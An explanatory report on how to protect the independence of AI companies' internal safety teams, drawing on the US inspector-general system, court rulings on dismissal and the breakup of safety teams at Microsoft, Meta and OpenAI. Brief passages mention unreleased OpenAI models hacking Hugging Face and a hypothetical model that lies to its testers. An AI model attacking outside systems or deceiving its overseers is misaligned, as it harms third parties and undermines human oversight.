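# Independence of safety research teams inside AI companies: what protects it and what does not

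## What independence means for a safety team inside an AI company

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ researchers to find out whether those systems are dangerous and how they affect users. This work usually requires unreleased models, training records and data on customer use, which only employees can access. As a result, the people who learn of a problem first tend to be paid by the business that will lose money if anyone acts on it. A safety team is independent to the extent that it can reach an unwelcome conclusion and report it to whoever needs to know, even if the company's managers would prefer otherwise.

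Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". That claim is hard to dispute for models that nobody outside the company can use, though the three were arguing their own case. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies far more powerful than anything on sale. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Outsiders cannot check whether the employees' fears or the companies' assurances are justified.

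This problem is usually called a structural conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, applies the term to developers who compete on capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. It lists internal pressure on safety teams to test less or sign off early to meet a launch date as one symptom. This pressure does not require bad intent, since a manager who has a launch in ten days and sincerely believes the model is fine will push in the same direction as a cynical one.

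### Safety research teams and impacts teams

A safety research team studies and tests whether a company's models are dangerous or misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, several groups there share this work. One studies the risks of current models and how to keep future ones harmless, another stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do, and a third examines how models work internally. Korbak and colleagues say that at OpenAI they ran tests for misaligned behaviour, studied whether humans can still follow a model's written reasoning, and helped investigate unreleased AI models' hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

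An impacts team studies how the company's products affect users, the economy and society. Anthropic has one that measures how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another, and nearly 81,000 users took part in one of its studies. OpenAI's economic research team says in *The "How" and "Why"* that it studies layoffs, new kinds of work, how firms adopt AI and who gains economic power. Each company decides where to draw the line between the two sorts of team. When Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute in 2026 under its co-founder Jack Clark, it put the stress-testers in the same unit as the societal impacts and economics researchers.

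A safety research team faces different pressures, though, because it delivers bad news before a launch, and acting on that news means delaying the launch. The simplest way to pressure such a team is to give it too little time to make findings, rather than dispute the ones it makes. Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its release.

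An impacts team mostly studies products that already have paying customers. Its findings don't delay launches, but journalists, regulators and litigants can use them, so the team is more likely to face pressure over what it publishes. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic's societal impacts team told The Verge that his job was to find "inconvenient truths" that technology companies have reasons not to publicise (*It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*). Four people told Wired that OpenAI had become guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms (*OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued to staff that a company that releases AI should build solutions as well as raise problems. That is a fair point, but it doesn't justify keeping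 quiet about the problems while the company works on solutions.

A charter written around pre-release testing will do little to protect an impacts team. Such a team most needs the right to publish its findings after a limited review, without management's approval.

### Six ways to silence a critic

A manager who dislikes a finding can argue against it, which is legitimate, and the manager is sometimes right. A manager can instead leave the finding unanswered and act against the people who made it. There are six main ways to do this. The examples below are all set at an imaginary company with a new model due in March.

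1. Dismiss the person. A researcher reports that the model lies to its testers. Three weeks later the company ends her employment over a late expense claim.
2. Dissolve the unit. The chief executive announces that safety is now everybody's job and spreads the team's eleven members across the product groups, where each of them answers to a manager with a launch date.
3. Cut its resources. The team keeps its name and its head, but loses 80% of its computing power, so a test that used to take one week takes five.
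4. Withhold information. The team receives an early version of the model for testing. It learns about the final version, which can also browse the web and spend money, from the press release.
5. Block or edit its reports. The impacts team finds that heavy users of the company's chatbot grow lonelier. The communications department holds the paper for three rounds of review and then takes out the main number.
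6. Leave its post vacant. The head of safety retires. For fourteen months a deputy fills in, who would like the job permanently and knows who will decide.

Of the six methods, only dismissal is likely to make the news. The other five look like ordinary management, and sometimes they are, since companies reorganise, budgets shrink, and lawyers find real trade secrets in draft papers. Outsiders, and even board members, often can't tell from the act alone whether a reorganisation is a reprisal. If a contract stops the chief executive from firing the head of safety, the chief executive can still cut the team's computing budget, so protecting a team against one method may only lead the company to use another.

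### Formal and actual independence

Independence has no standard definition even for government watchdogs, according to *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. The report cites an older view from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that independence is largely a state of mind, which third parties cannot easily assess. GAO's *Inspectors General* (2020) separates independence of mind, meaning actual freedom from outside influence on one's judgement, from independence in appearance, meaning that a reasonable and informed outsider would see no cause to doubt it. The two can differ. When GAO surveyed permanent inspectors general about acting ones, who fill the post while it is vacant, most did not think acting inspectors general were inherently less independent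 of mind, but most did think they were less independent in appearance.

Structural independence is protection that comes from rules about appointment, removal, money, access and publication, so it does not depend on the goodwill of current managers. These rules cannot make people think independently, but they can remove some of the means of punishing them for it. GAO accepts that an audit office can be structurally independent inside the body it audits if the law provides certain safeguards. The legislature must be told when the office's head is removed, and why. The office must report regularly to the legislature or another independent governing body. The audited body may not interfere with the start, scope, timing or completion of an audit, or with the content or timing of the report. The office must also have sole authority to hire, promote and dismiss its staff. Very few corporate safety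 teams could meet all these conditions, but none of these safeguards requires a team to be outside the company.

A safety team's formal independence is the freedom its written rules grant, and its actual independence is how freely it acts in practice. Kempf and Cabrera (2019), in *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General*, use the legal terms, de jure and de facto, and treat the link between the two as something to test. A team can have either without the other. A team with no written protections may speak freely for years under a tolerant chief executive, then lose that freedom when a new one arrives. A team with an excellent charter may still have learned to avoid certain questions.

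Even formal independence is weak at AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies. Seven scored zero on internal audit, a function that checks whether a company's risk controls work as management intends. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. These scores rate only published commitments, so they don't show whether researchers at any of the companies are free to speak.

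### How the inspector general system works

The US federal government has the longest experience with this kind of protection. An inspector general heads an office inside a government agency that audits and investigates the agency. In the 1970s congressional investigators found widespread inefficiency at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and weak audit units that had failed to deal with it. They recommended putting all of the department's auditors and investigators under one official who would report directly to the secretary and run no programmes. Congress created the post in 1976 and extended the model to other agencies in the Inspector General Act of 1978, which began with 12 offices. The Congressional Research Service reports that there were 70 by July 2026. The Senate committee behind the Act saw an inherent conflict of interest wherever auditors work for the person whose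 programmes they audit. A safety researcher who reports to a product executive is in much the same position.

Inspectors general in the U.S. government answer to both their agency head and Congress. Under the U.S. Code, those at the larger agencies report within the agency only to the head or the second in rank. The head has general supervision over them but may not stop an audit or investigation from starting, proceeding or finishing, with some exceptions for national security. Inspectors general must also keep Congress informed of problems. Twice a year they give a report to the agency head, who has 30 days to pass it to Congress and may attach comments but may not change the text. For a particularly serious or flagrant problem, the limit is seven days. AI companies also have to decide how leaders can respond to findings without changing them, and they mostly handle this through their communications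 departments.

Other provisions protect inspectors general against the remaining ways of silencing a critic, with varying success. Inspectors general have a right of direct access to their agency's records, and they can issue subpoenas and hire their own staff. In most of the executive branch, the president's budget must show Congress both the amount the inspector general originally requested and the amount the president proposes. At the larger agencies, a deputy whom the inspector general has named in advance takes over automatically when the post is vacant, although the president may choose another qualified official after giving notice. Dissolving an office is hard because a statute created it. After the Trump administration moved the work of the US Agency for International Development into the State Department, the agency's inspector general's office continued to operate, and it now oversees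 the same funds there.

Inspectors general are least protected against dismissal. The president may remove one for any reason after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive explanation, a condition President Trump did not meet when he removed 18 of them in early 2025. This is a notice rule. For-cause protection is stronger because it allows removal only for listed reasons, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The Postal Service's inspector general has it, but nearly all the others do not.

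The president nominates and the Senate confirms inspectors general for cabinet departments and other large agencies. At most smaller bodies, the agency head appoints the inspector general and can remove them. Each kind accounts for 35 of the 70 posts. An AI company's head of safety resembles the second kind, because the chief executive hires and can fire them, but no statute establishes the position.

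Kempf and Cabrera used this split to test whether formal independence produces actual independence. They counted the audits completed and investigations closed by 54 offices, using each office's 21 half-yearly reports from April 2005 to September 2015. If the legal protections fully insulated the offices, output should not have varied with the politics around them, but it varied with who was president and with how close an office stood to the president. Offices whose heads had gone through Senate confirmation also produced more than those whose heads the agency had picked. Kempf and Cabrera stress that they found no evidence of anyone directing the offices' work, and a count of audits cannot show whether auditors softened them. Still, the results are some evidence that the method of appointment matters, and that good rules leave a gap between formal and actual independence.

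Independence and veto power are separate, and a company can grant either without the other. Inspectors general, for example, are independent but cannot halt a programme. They investigate, report and recommend, and other people decide. A head of safety who must sign off every release, but whom the chief executive can replace at will, has a veto but very little independence.

### Ombudsmen

An ombudsman receives complaints from people who believe that an organisation has treated them unfairly or is doing something wrong. Governments, universities and companies all have them. An ombudsman can inquire, mediate and recommend, but usually cannot order anything. An inspector general has auditors and a legal right to the files, whereas an ombudsman relies mostly on confidentiality and a reputation for fairness. This makes the office easy to set up and easy to ignore. Its main value to safety researchers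 is that they can raise a concern with someone other than the manager who caused it.

### Where the comparison with government stops

The independence of inspectors general depends on statutes, which must comply with the Constitution. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that Congress may not limit the president to removing members of the Federal Trade Commission for cause, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The case was not about inspectors general, but the ruling would now be an obstacle if Congress wanted to give for-cause protection to those whom the president appoints.

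AI companies are governed by contract and corporate law, so the doctrines of presidential power that limit job protections in government don't apply to them. US employment is ordinarily at will, meaning an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, but a company is free to offer better terms. A board could, for example, sign a contract that gives the head of safety a five-year term and allows dismissal only for cause. Critics of similar protections for inspectors general object that they can keep a poor performer in the job, and the same objection would apply here. A larger problem is that a company can remove these protections more easily than the government can. Changing the terms of an inspector general's office takes an act of Congress, while a company can usually amend its own policies and charters, often through the same executives the rules were supposed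 to restrain.

A company also has no equivalent of Congress, to which inspectors general report. Congress controls an agency's money and does not work for the agency's head. The nearest equivalent in a company is the board, but directors must look after the company's commercial interests as well as its safety.

The last difference is that safety researchers routinely help to build a model's safeguards, advise on the release and then test the result. GAO explains that, under the government's audit standards, auditors who take on management responsibilities for the body they audit create a threat to independence so serious that no safeguard can cure it. The researchers' mix of roles comes close to this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) would keep internal auditors separate from both safety and product teams, and warns against letting people audit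 controls they recently helped to design. Inspectors general may soon have a similar problem, because recent administrations have involved them in developing anti-fraud programmes that they might later have to criticise. An AI company can separate the builders from the testers, or bring in an outside organisation to check the safety team's work. If it does neither, strong protection against dismissal will make the researchers more secure, but they will still be testing safeguards they helped to build.

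## Appointment, terms of office and protection against dismissal

Whoever can dismiss the head of a safety team can punish the team for a finding, so efforts to protect the team usually start with the rules on dismissal. An employer can keep the right to dismiss the head at will, or limit that right with a notice rule, a fixed term or for-cause protection. One contract can combine all three limits.

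| Rule | What the employer may not do | What the rule costs the employer |
|---|---|---|
| At-will employment | Dismiss for a reason the law forbids, such as race | Nothing |
| Notice rule | Dismiss before giving a named body notice and an explanation | A delay, and embarrassment if the explanation is poor |
| Fixed term | In government, often nothing extra; in a private contract, usually dismiss early without good cause | A search for a successor on a set date, even if the present head is excellent |
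| For-cause protection | Dismiss for a reason outside the list, such as disagreement or a change of priorities | The work of proving a cause, and the risk of keeping a mediocre head |

In government, a fixed term alone gives little protection against dismissal. James Comey had a ten-year term as director of the FBI, but the statute that set the term did not limit removal, and President Trump dismissed him in the fourth year. In the private sector, American courts usually require a company that hires someone for a set period and ends the job early without good cause to pay damages, unless the contract allowed early dismissal.

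The case of René Rocque shows how easily a watchdog can be removed without any of these limits. Pasternak recounts it in *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Rocque became acting inspector general at the Department of Education in January 2025. On May 23 she wrote to House committees that the department was denying and delaying her office's access to documents, staff and information, and on June 4 Trump removed her. The president may replace an acting head if the successor already works in an inspector general's office, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*. Pasternak calls the removal retaliation, and the timing supports that, but Trump needed no cause, so nobody had to establish the real reason.

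### The notice rule from 1978 to 2025

The Inspector General Act of 1978 originally required the president to tell both houses of Congress why he had removed an inspector general, but only after the removal. Garvey (2021) explains in *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* that the Justice Department had objected to a similar clause in an earlier bill as an improper restriction on the president's power. The Senate committee kept the requirement. It wrote that it expected some justification for a removal other than a wish to be rid of someone whose work "embarrasses the executive", but Congress did not write that expectation into the Act.

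When Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, he removed all the inspectors general he had inherited, about 15 people. He reappointed some of them after members of Congress protested. The rule entitled Congress to an explanation only after the officials had gone.

In 2008 Congress changed the rule to require the explanation at least 30 days before an inspector general's removal. The House had first approved a rule allowing removal only for cause, but inspectors general were divided on that idea, while most endorsed advance notice. The Senate committee hoped the 30 days would give Congress time to talk a president out of a political dismissal.

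President Obama's removal of Gerald Walpin in 2009 showed how little the new rule required. Walpin was inspector general of the agency that runs the AmeriCorps volunteer programme. Obama told Congress only that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Walpin, and placed him on paid leave for the 30-day notice period. Walpin sued and lost twice. The appeals court held that the explanation met the "minimal statutory mandate". It also reasoned that the Act delayed a removal for 30 days but didn't give the official a right to keep working during that time. The ruling meant that a president could comply with the notice rule by giving Congress a one-sentence, vague explanation and putting the official on paid leave for 30 days.

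Trump used the same method in 2020. By Garvey's count, he removed or replaced two permanent and two acting inspectors general over two months, while Pasternak counts five removals that year. One was the intelligence community's inspector general, who had shared with Congress a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Another, Steve Linick at the State Department, was investigating alleged misconduct by the secretary of state, according to *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* by the campaign group American Oversight. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removals, which "lost confidence" would clearly not satisfy.

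On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump ignored the rule and gave Congress neither notice nor reasons. A White House official sent the inspectors general identical two-sentence emails that ended their jobs "effective immediately" because of "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Trump said that he didn't know the people he had dismissed and that they were "not my people".

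Published counts of the dismissals differ, mainly because they end on different dates. Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general on January 24, 2025. On February 11 he dismissed Paul Martin of the US Agency for International Development, a day after Martin's office published a warning about the effects of staff cuts on humanitarian aid. Martin's dismissal brings the count for early 2025 to 18, and at least three later dismissals bring Pasternak's total to 21 or more. Counts of 15 probably come from the first reports, before all the names were known. A count of 19 would fit if it included Martin and one later dismissal.

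Garvey wrote in 2021 that the notice rule had arguably deterred presidents from removing inspectors general, since removals had been rare after 1978. Obama and Biden each removed one, according to Pasternak. Presidents may instead have been following a custom. That explanation fits the events of 2025 better, because a president disregarded the rule when it was at its strictest.

### Judge Reyes's ruling

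Eight of the 17 sued for reinstatement and back pay in February 2025, in Storch v. Hegseth. Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled on September 24, 2025.

The judge first found that Trump had broken the law by giving Congress no notice and no rationale. She called the violation "obvious", as Law&Crime reported in *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. The government argued that the notice requirement was an unconstitutional limit on the president. Eric Soskin, one of the dismissed inspectors general, formerly of the Transportation Department, filed a brief supporting the government. He argued that at-will removal is the "overwhelming default rule" under the Constitution (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, 2025).

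Reyes assumed that the Act was valid, without settling that argument, and considered what remedy the eight could have. A court may order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, which roughly means harm that a later payment cannot make good. Nobody disputed that the president could remove inspectors general, so the breach had deprived the plaintiffs of only the 30 days they should have stayed in office. Reyes held that losing those 30 days was not irreparable.

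She also saw that reinstating the eight would achieve little, because Trump could send Congress a notice with reasons and lawfully remove them 30 days later. At a hearing in March, she had raised the possibility that he would also put them on leave immediately. She therefore refused to reinstate them, although she wrote that they "deserved better from their government".

Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter, which it did in June 2026. On July 20 she set August dates for the first steps towards a final judgment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case: Storch v. Hegseth*. By then the docket showed no ruling on back pay and no appeal.

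By Reyes's reasoning, an employer who breaks a 30-day notice rule deprives the employee of a month in the job and may owe at most about a month's pay. Eighteen months after the dismissals, the government had not had to pay even that. After Reyes found that the president had broken the law, he still dismissed the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank in October 2025, again without proper notice or a rationale.

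A notice rule still has some value, because a specific reason takes more effort to write than "changing priorities" and other people can check whether it is true. But the body that receives the notice must be willing to use its own powers. In 2025, the top Republican and the top Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Trump to demand the missing reasons. They had received no answer by the time of the ruling, as CBS News reported in *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*, and the Senate had meanwhile confirmed a successor to one of the eight watchdogs. An AI company's board could also receive a notice about its head of safety and not use its powers.

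### For-cause protection in the Supreme Court

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases about for-cause protection, which bars dismissing an official without cause. Chief Justice Roberts wrote both opinions. Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission lost the protection by 6 votes to 3, while Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, kept it by 5 votes to 4.

Trump had removed Slaughter, saying her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for cause, a limit the Court had upheld in 1935 in Humphrey's Executor. The Court overruled that precedent, reasoning that Article II gives all executive power to the president alone, who must therefore be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it. The Court treated the commission's powers to make binding rules, enforce them and sue people in the government's name as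 executive power.

In Cook's case, Trump had written that he had reason to believe she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. The Court refused to let him remove her while her lawsuit continued. The majority held that "cause" must imply unfitness for the job, and cannot just mean that the president would prefer someone more agreeable, according to a summary of the two decisions by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Trump also had to give Cook some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The majority accepted the Federal Reserve's protection because Congress had kept its predecessors, the First and Second Banks of the United States, free of presidential control. The dissenters in Slaughter's case asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. According to the Congressional Research Service, similar protections at dozens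 of other agencies are now on "precarious legal footing".

Neither decision limits what a company may promise its head of safety, because a chief executive has no constitutional power that such a promise could infringe. The board appoints the chief executive, sets that person's powers, and can keep decisions about the head of safety for itself. It can also reject the view that good management requires one person to control everyone who works for the company.

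Cook's case also shows a weakness of for-cause protection. An employer who wants to remove someone but cannot do so for disagreement has a motive to search for misconduct. William Pulte, who heads the Federal Housing Finance Agency, accused Cook and at least three other people of mortgage fraud, all of whom Pasternak describes as perceived enemies of Trump. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the allegation against Cook was true. A procedure for testing the evidence matters as much as the list of causes, because almost anyone's past contains something an opponent could use.

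### Who decides whether there was cause

The Supreme Court left open whether Congress can still protect officials appointed by department heads from dismissal. Trial judges have so far held that it can. In the first ruling on the question after Slaughter, Judge Michael Nachmanoff upheld this protection for Mary Comans, whom the government had dismissed as chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. He relied on an 1886 precedent about a naval cadet, as Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) explain in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*.

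In a second case, the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York and James Comey's daughter, by email on July 16, 2025, citing only the Constitution and "the laws of the United States". In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) explained that the civil service statute allows the government to remove prosecutors like her "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and a chance to be heard. On October 26, 2026, he held the dismissal unlawful and granted back pay, according to Law360's *Maurene Comey Illegally Fired, Entitled To Pay, Judge Holds*.

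The order restored Comey's employment only up to December 20, 2025, because Furman inferred that she had found another job by then (EconoTimes, *Judge Orders Maurene Comey’s Employment Restored Through Dec. 20, 2025*, 2026). She won about five months' pay after 15 months, and the Justice Department has appealed (Lorrain, *Judge Rules Against Politicalization of DOJ’s Workforce*, 2026). For-cause protection helped her more than the notice rule had helped the inspectors general, but it did not keep her in the job.

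Comey and Comans could bring their cases in a district court only because the government had relied on the Constitution instead of the civil service statute. Federal employees must normally challenge a dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, as Comans at first did. The president can now remove that board's members at will, and its two remaining members have ruled that they cannot hear appeals from anyone an agency can describe as an "inferior officer", which includes many senior officials. Baker and colleagues conclude that employees no longer get an impartial hearing there. A company can easily create the same problem by letting the chief executive decide whether the head of safety's conduct counts as "cause", or replace the people who decide. A for-cause clause then adds little to at-will employment.

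### Whether it matters who appoints

Kempf and Cabrera's comparison of 54 watchdog offices from 2005 to 2015 is evidence on who should appoint a watchdog. Offices produced more when the president, rather than the agency, had chosen their head. Output also varied with who was president, though the pattern differed between audits and investigations. Kempf and Cabrera suggest that audits, which can question a programme before anything has gone wrong, may be political by nature.

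These results weakly support having a watchdog appointed by someone above the managers it examines. The period covers only two presidents, George W. Bush and Barack Obama, so any difference between them could also reflect how the financial crisis and stimulus spending changed what there was to audit after January 2009. Presidential appointees also tend to work at larger agencies, and statistical adjustments rarely remove the effects of such differences completely.

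Counts of output are also a poor measure of independence. An office that completes 40 audits of travel expenses in six months looks more productive than one that spends the same period on a single audit of a failing weapons programme. Such counts leave out the subjects an office avoided. For the same reason, a lab that reports how many safety tests its team ran has not shown that the team is independent.

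An employer can also avoid appointing anyone and leave a temporary head in charge. GAO found that 53 of 64 inspector general offices had a vacancy at some point in fiscal years 2007 to 2016, lasting from about two weeks to six years in total. GAO surveyed nine acting heads and a sample of employees who had worked under one. On questions about planning and carrying out the work, at least eight of the nine heads reported no effect. Between 49% and 69% of employees, depending on the question, also saw no effect, while 8% to 24% saw a negative effect and 6% to 13% a positive one.

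About 36% of employees thought morale had suffered under an acting head. Some 16% thought having an acting head made it harder to get documents on time, while 7% thought it helped. Permanent inspectors general had the strongest doubts about how independent an acting head looked while applying for the permanent job.

GAO's 2017 survey is fairly good evidence that a vacancy need not damage routine work. It is weaker evidence about politically dangerous work, because acting heads were partly judging themselves and few audits in any office threaten the people in charge. It was also done years before Rocque's removal. An AI company should probably worry less about a three-month vacancy than about a deputy who spends a year trying to impress the chief executive.

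### Fixed terms

Some federal officials have a fixed term as well as protection from dismissal. The Postal Service's inspector general serves seven years. Federal Reserve governors serve 14 years. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, serves a single 15-year term and can be removed by Congress only for listed causes or by impeachment. The 14-year and 15-year terms are longer than any presidency, since nobody can be elected to more than two four-year terms as president.

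A 2007 House bill would have given every inspector general a renewable seven-year term and allowed earlier removal only for permanent incapacity, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, a felony conviction or conduct involving moral turpitude. In its testimony on the bill, GAO reported that most members of a panel of serving and former inspectors general, managers and scholars had opposed a fixed term, because it could disrupt working relationships and because agencies needed to be able to remove a poor performer. Some had liked the idea because it would relieve the immediate pressure of possible removal. Another worry was that a protected inspector general would become isolated from the agency's head and so learn less about the agency.

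These objections are reasonable, and the last applies strongly to a safety team. Researchers learn about a planned model partly because product teams talk to them, and a head whom nobody can dismiss may be invited to fewer of those discussions. But the panel met in 2006, when presidents rarely removed inspectors general and for-cause protection seemed to solve a minor problem. After the events of 2025, its members might well have weighed the objections differently.

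The bill's renewable term would have put pressure on anyone who wanted a second term to please whoever grants it, especially as the first term ran out. There is little direct evidence of this effect on watchdogs. The closest is probably the concern GAO found about acting heads who apply for the permanent job, since they also depend on whoever makes the appointment. A single term avoids this problem, but it leaves the holder looking for other work in the final year, and an AI safety researcher's most likely employers are the company itself and its competitors.

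### Choices for an AI company

The board should approve both the hiring and the dismissal of the head of safety, and the chief executive should not vote on either. The chief executive can still propose candidates, since they will have to work with whoever is hired. Dismissal could require more than a simple majority, as it does under federal rules for some inspectors general. An agency run by a board can remove its inspector general only if two-thirds of the board agree in writing, and the Postal Service needs the written agreement of at least seven governors. A two-thirds vote of directors who do not work for the company would be a reasonable equivalent, but it will not help if the chief executive controls who sits on the board.

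A fixed term is useful at a company mainly because it removes the yearly question of whether the head of the safety team will stay, and a single term of about five years would be enough for that. A 15-year term would make little sense in a field that changes every few months, and no term is certain to outlast a founder who may run the company for decades. The contract could fix a payment for completing the term, so that the head has less need to impress a future employer. A payment agreed at the start is safer than a promise of another job inside the company, because the chief executive would have a say in that job.

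The list of causes for dismissal should include serious misconduct, lasting incapacity and a documented failure to do the work. The last cause addresses the objection about poor performers, provided the board has set out in advance what the work is. The list should exclude loss of confidence, changed priorities and disagreement with a finding. Breach of confidentiality needs the most careful drafting. Safety researchers handle secrets every day and have to discuss some of them with people outside the team, so a broad clause would give a hostile manager a pretext for dismissal at any time. The contract should state which disclosures are always allowed.

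Before any vote, the head should receive the evidence in writing, a set time to answer it, and a chance to speak to the directors without the chief executive in the room. The first two steps are close to the minimum that the Supreme Court required for Cook. An outside arbitrator, whom the company cannot replace during the case, should settle any dispute over whether the cause is real. The head should also keep working, with access to the team's records, until the process ends. Otherwise the company can send the head home on the first day, as Obama did to Walpin. If there is a real security risk, the board can suspend access and put in charge a deputy whom the head named in advance.

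Money matters more in a dismissal at an AI company than in government because much of the pay is in shares. Suppose a head of safety receives $6 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, so she gains ownership of a quarter of them after each year of work. If the company dismisses her after the first year, it keeps the remaining $4.5 million. Her contract can remove this threat by requiring the company, if it dismisses her without cause, to vest all her remaining shares at once and pay her salary for the rest of her term. The same terms should apply if she resigns because the company has cut her pay or taken away her duties, since a manager could otherwise force her out without formally dismissing her.

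These payments would protect the person in the post better than the post itself. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford $4.5 million to remove a critic before a launch. A lawsuit would probably not return her to the job either, because American courts usually award money for breach of contract and seldom force a private employer to take someone back. The board vote and the hearing therefore have to come before the dismissal takes effect.

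The other members of the team need some protection too, because a chief executive who cannot dismiss the head can still dismiss the researcher who wrote the report. Giving every researcher a five-year term would be expensive and would make it hard to correct hiring mistakes. A cheaper rule is to require the head's written consent to dismiss a member of the team, and to have the board hear any case where the head and the chief executive disagree. The contracts should also treat abolishing a job as dismissal without cause, so that the company cannot use it to avoid these rules.

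## Protecting the team itself from being dissolved or merged

A company can end a safety team without breaking the researchers' contracts. If it moves eleven safety researchers into eleven product groups on the same pay, the head of safety may keep the title but have nobody left to lead. A rule that allows dismissal only for cause does not apply, because the company has dismissed nobody.

Microsoft ended its ethics and society team in two steps. The team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products, and in 2020 it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording of the meeting that followed. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the staff that Microsoft's leaders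 wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He also said of the team, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving." On March 6, 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

### Six reorganisations from 2022 to 2026

Meta and OpenAI have broken up similar teams. Fortune (2022) and Verdict reported the two cases at Meta. The main accounts of the OpenAI cases are *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* by Brundage, who headed one of the teams; Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*; and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

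| Date | Team | What the company did | What the company said | Where the staff and work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation (about two dozen people) | Disbanded it | It remained committed to the team's aims | Most staff to other roles, with no guarantee of a job for everyone |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Cut it to about seven people, then abolished it | Product teams would do more of the work | Most staff to other parts of Microsoft in 2022; a separate Office of Responsible AI continued to write the rules |
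| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Split it up | The move would put more resources into generative AI | Most staff to the generative AI product team, the rest to AI infrastructure |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Disbanded it as its head resigned | It supported his decision to do research outside the industry | Economists to the new chief economist; other staff to various teams; some projects to Mission Alignment |
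| Early 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment (seven people) | Disbanded it | It had given the staff other roles | Staff to other teams; the head became "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Split its work by subject, according to the Financial Times | It was "streamlining"; later, that it had not disbanded the team | Separate leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement; the former head to research on self-improving AI |

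OpenAI disputes the last case, that of its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, adding that the research leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW notes that the newspaper had described much the same arrangement. OpenAI and the Financial Times mostly disagree about whether several leads with separate subjects still make up a team.

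Meta's Responsible AI team, like Microsoft's, shrank before it was disbanded. Meta had laid off some of its members earlier in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. A rule that applied only when a company formally abolished a team would have taken effect too late to prevent much of the damage at either company.

### How to tell integration from closure

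Companies usually reply that safety staff have more influence when they work beside the people who build the product. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave this reason in July 2026 when he merged the safety and research teams under one leader. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Holmes made a similar case in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* in 2024, after OpenAI moved its Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm.

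The argument has some force. Researchers who first see a model a week before launch can do little about a problem except ask for a delay, while researchers who were there during training might have prevented it. A central team can also end up writing warnings that nobody acts on. In 2022 Microsoft's ethics team warned that the company's new image generator could produce imitations almost impossible to tell from living artists' work, and proposed blocking artists' names from prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing this, while Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns. If the employees are right, the team had little influence on that launch even while it existed.

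But Microsoft's choice of which team to abolish does not fit the argument well. A former employee said product staff would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and not know how to apply them, and that the ethics team's job was to show them how. Microsoft kept the office that wrote the principles and abolished the team that was already working with the designers. The company did say it had spent six years adding people accountable for its AI principles, both in its product teams and in the central office, so others may have taken over that job.

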